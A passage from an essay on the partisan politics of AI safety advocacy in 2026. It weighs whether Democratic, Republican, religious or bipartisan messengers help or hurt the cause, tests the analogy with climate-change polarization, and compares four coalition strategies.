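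The same caution applies to the industry's losses, since many of the Republicans it backed would have lost anyway. A fairer test would compare each candidate with similar candidates of the same party whom neither fund had supported or opposed. Voters' anger about data centers also contributed to Democratic victories, according to Chow (2026) in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, and a voter who objects to a data center may have no view on AI risk.

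Public First has bipartisan leaders, but voters may still see an AI company as its messenger because much of its money comes from Anthropic. Many voters and Trump allies distrust AI companies. At the Pro-Human Assembly, Sanders told AI executives to stop pouring money into super PACs. He meant the ones that attack supporters of regulation, but a voter could easily apply the demand to Anthropic's $20 million too.

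### Conservative and religious messengers

Some groups focus on audiences that Democrats are unlikely to reach. One of them, Humans First, is led by Amy Kremer, whose previous organization held the rally in Washington on January 6, 2021, before Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol. In September 2026, Humans First was running a 35-stop bus tour against data centers. Kremer also spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly. She is clearly not secretly working for the Democrats, but many Democrats would refuse to appear with her.

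Clergy from several denominations also took part in the assembly, along with parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Roy framed the issue in religious terms, telling the audience that "God gave us dominion over this planet." This gives Christian conservatives a reason to want humans in charge of AI that doesn't depend on left-wing arguments.

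The clearest result so far is in Florida, where Republican governor Ron DeSantis directed state agencies in March 2026 to work with the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group. Together they would work on a training course for crisis counselors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as friends or partners. But the work concerns children and vulnerable users, and DeSantis may support local protections while opposing broader rules, as he did on climate change.

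There is little evidence that an AI safety group's choice of messenger affects opinion. A group could look for an effect by repeating Matthew Goldberg's test of conservative climate advertisements with a pastor or a retired general as the messenger. The study would probably cost less than a large campaign.

### The argument from climate change

People who warn against partisan allies usually have climate change in mind. Their argument has four premises:

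1. Partisan messengers split opinion on climate change.
2. Partisan messengers would split opinion on AI risk in the same way.
3. Laws stall once the parties are split.
4. Advocates can choose who speaks for their cause.

If all four are true, advocates should avoid becoming one party's allies.

Some writers in the AI safety movement blame the polarization of climate change less on Democratic politicians than on fossil fuel companies, which worked to make climate action look like a left-wing cause, and on activists, who made this easier by campaigning on many other issues. Republicans open to climate action then felt they were being offered a package of causes, most of which they disliked. These writers want AI safety advocates to argue about licenses, chips and treaties and to keep quiet in public about housing, immigration and the Middle East. One of them compares advocates who speak out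 on such issues to an astronomer who announces that an asteroid may hit the earth and then spends her evenings arguing about zoning, which would make people doubt how worried she was.

This advice is sensible and easy to follow, but it wouldn't have helped Al Gore much, because conservatives knew he was a Democrat even though *An Inconvenient Truth* stuck to its subject.

Others, mostly in effective altruism, worry that one party will reject AI safety altogether, since that party would eventually govern. They point to issues that largely escaped party conflict, such as aviation safety and the ozone layer, where experts and industry worked out much of the solution together. They suggest regular briefings for both parties, a confidential system for AI companies to share accident reports, and early access for journalists of different leanings. They would also keep some distance from campaigners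 against biased AI, without opposing them, because Republicans associate that cause with the left.

One weakness of the ozone comparison is that chemical companies could sell substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer, but an AI company told to stop building more powerful models has no equivalent product to sell. AI is more like fossil fuels in this respect.

### Objections and replies

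The weakest premise seems to be that advocates can choose who speaks. Nobody in AI safety chose Gavin Newsom or Josh Shapiro as messengers, and both had their own political reasons to take up the issue. Sanders recruits experts himself. In September 2026 he arranged for Hinton, Tegmark and the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra to brief senators, as Common Dreams reported. Opponents also influence who becomes associated with an issue, as Fox News did with Gore.

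Advocates reply that they still have some influence because they decide whom to invite, whom to fund and whose bill to praise. The Future of Life Institute, for example, could have held its event with Sanders alone. Advocates can also spend more time on politicians who would not otherwise speak up. But this reply defends a weaker premise than the original, because if Democrats will talk about AI risk anyway, advocates can add Republican voices but can't do much to remove Democratic ones.

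The Biden years cast doubt on the idea that public messengers cause the partisan split. AI safety researchers did much of their work with Joe Biden's administration quietly, through meetings and expert advice, and few voters could have named any of them. Republicans still opposed the resulting executive order on AI. Their 2024 platform promised to repeal it and described it as a vehicle for left-wing ideas.

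But a Democratic president who signs a policy becomes a prominent messenger for it, however discreet his advisers were. Defenders of the climate argument can therefore count this case in their favor, since it suggests that groups working quietly still need to work with both parties.

AI might also divide people along lines other than party. Sanders wants a treaty with China and Bannon wants to isolate it, which looks like a dispute between internationalists and nationalists, and both parties contain both. But Trump's voters are already especially keen to stay ahead of China, so this division could become partisan fairly quickly.

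Some advocates reject the idea that progress on an issue stalls when the parties split over it. They think a cause needs powerful champions, whatever their party, and that one senator who will fight for a bill helps more than a dozen who only agree that AI is worrying. The climate law that Democrats passed alone in 2022 supports this view, although Republicans repealed part of it three years later. The parties can also agree on some rules within a divided issue. For example, large majorities of both parties want to keep guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders.

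How much the repeal matters depends on when the danger comes. A law that lasts three years could be enough if the next three years are the most dangerous, but if the risk keeps growing as models become more powerful, a law that disappears after the next election would be gone when it was needed most. There are also some goals that one party can't achieve alone, such as a treaty like the one Sanders wants, which needs two-thirds of the Senate.

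The last objection is that the usual remedy, recruiting celebrities from both sides, could backfire. Bannon may attract some Republicans but drive away Democrats who consider him dangerous, and Sanders may do the reverse. The worry is reasonable, because Trump's vaccine endorsement did more harm than good when Democrats heard it too. The best evidence against this objection is the success of the bipartisan coalition that Flores and colleagues tested, but that coalition consisted of unnamed politicians, whereas Bannon's opponents know his history well.

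### Four strategies

Judging by the experiments, advocates who seek allies from both parties get the most protection against backlash. But they have to limit themselves to positions both parties can accept, which on China may be very little. They also depend on Republican allies continuing to support them, and John McCain and Newt Gingrich both backed away from climate action after supporting it.

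Relying on **non-politicians only** avoids that problem, because scientists and pastors don't face primaries. But they can still become partisan figures, as Anthony Fauci apparently did during the pandemic. This may already be happening on AI. In his attack on the Pro-Human Assembly, Leonard called Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic in alarm, a "supposed expert" standing beside the radical left. Relying on non-politicians also won't stop politicians from talking about AI, so the public will hear from them anyway.

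Working with **the party in power** means approaching whoever currently makes the decisions. Bannon's call for executive action is a version of this, since Trump could act without waiting for Congress. Trump's support would also be the strongest signal Republicans could get from their own party. But advocates would have to court a president who calls the risk a hoax, and a later president could undo his orders as easily as he undid Biden's. From January 2027, Democrats will run Congress while Trump is in the White House, so it won't be clear which party counts as the one in power.

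The remaining choice is **one committed party**, which today would be the Democrats. Some people in AI safety think their movement has been too wary of the left. They argue that the left's suspicion of corporate power would have made safety-minded researchers slower to join the companies now racing to build advanced AI, and that AI controlled by a few people could itself lead to disaster. Critics answer that much of the left doesn't believe AI is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that some people see apocalyptic warnings as more industry hype. Sanders doesn't, and more Democrats came to agree with him in the autumn of 2026. Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after he spoke at the assembly. But even a united Democratic Party could not pass most AI bills alone.

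Different groups can follow different strategies. A group with conservative staff can work with Republicans while another works with Democrats, and neither has to defend the other's political allies. But reporters and opponents may treat them all as one movement, especially if the same few donors fund them.
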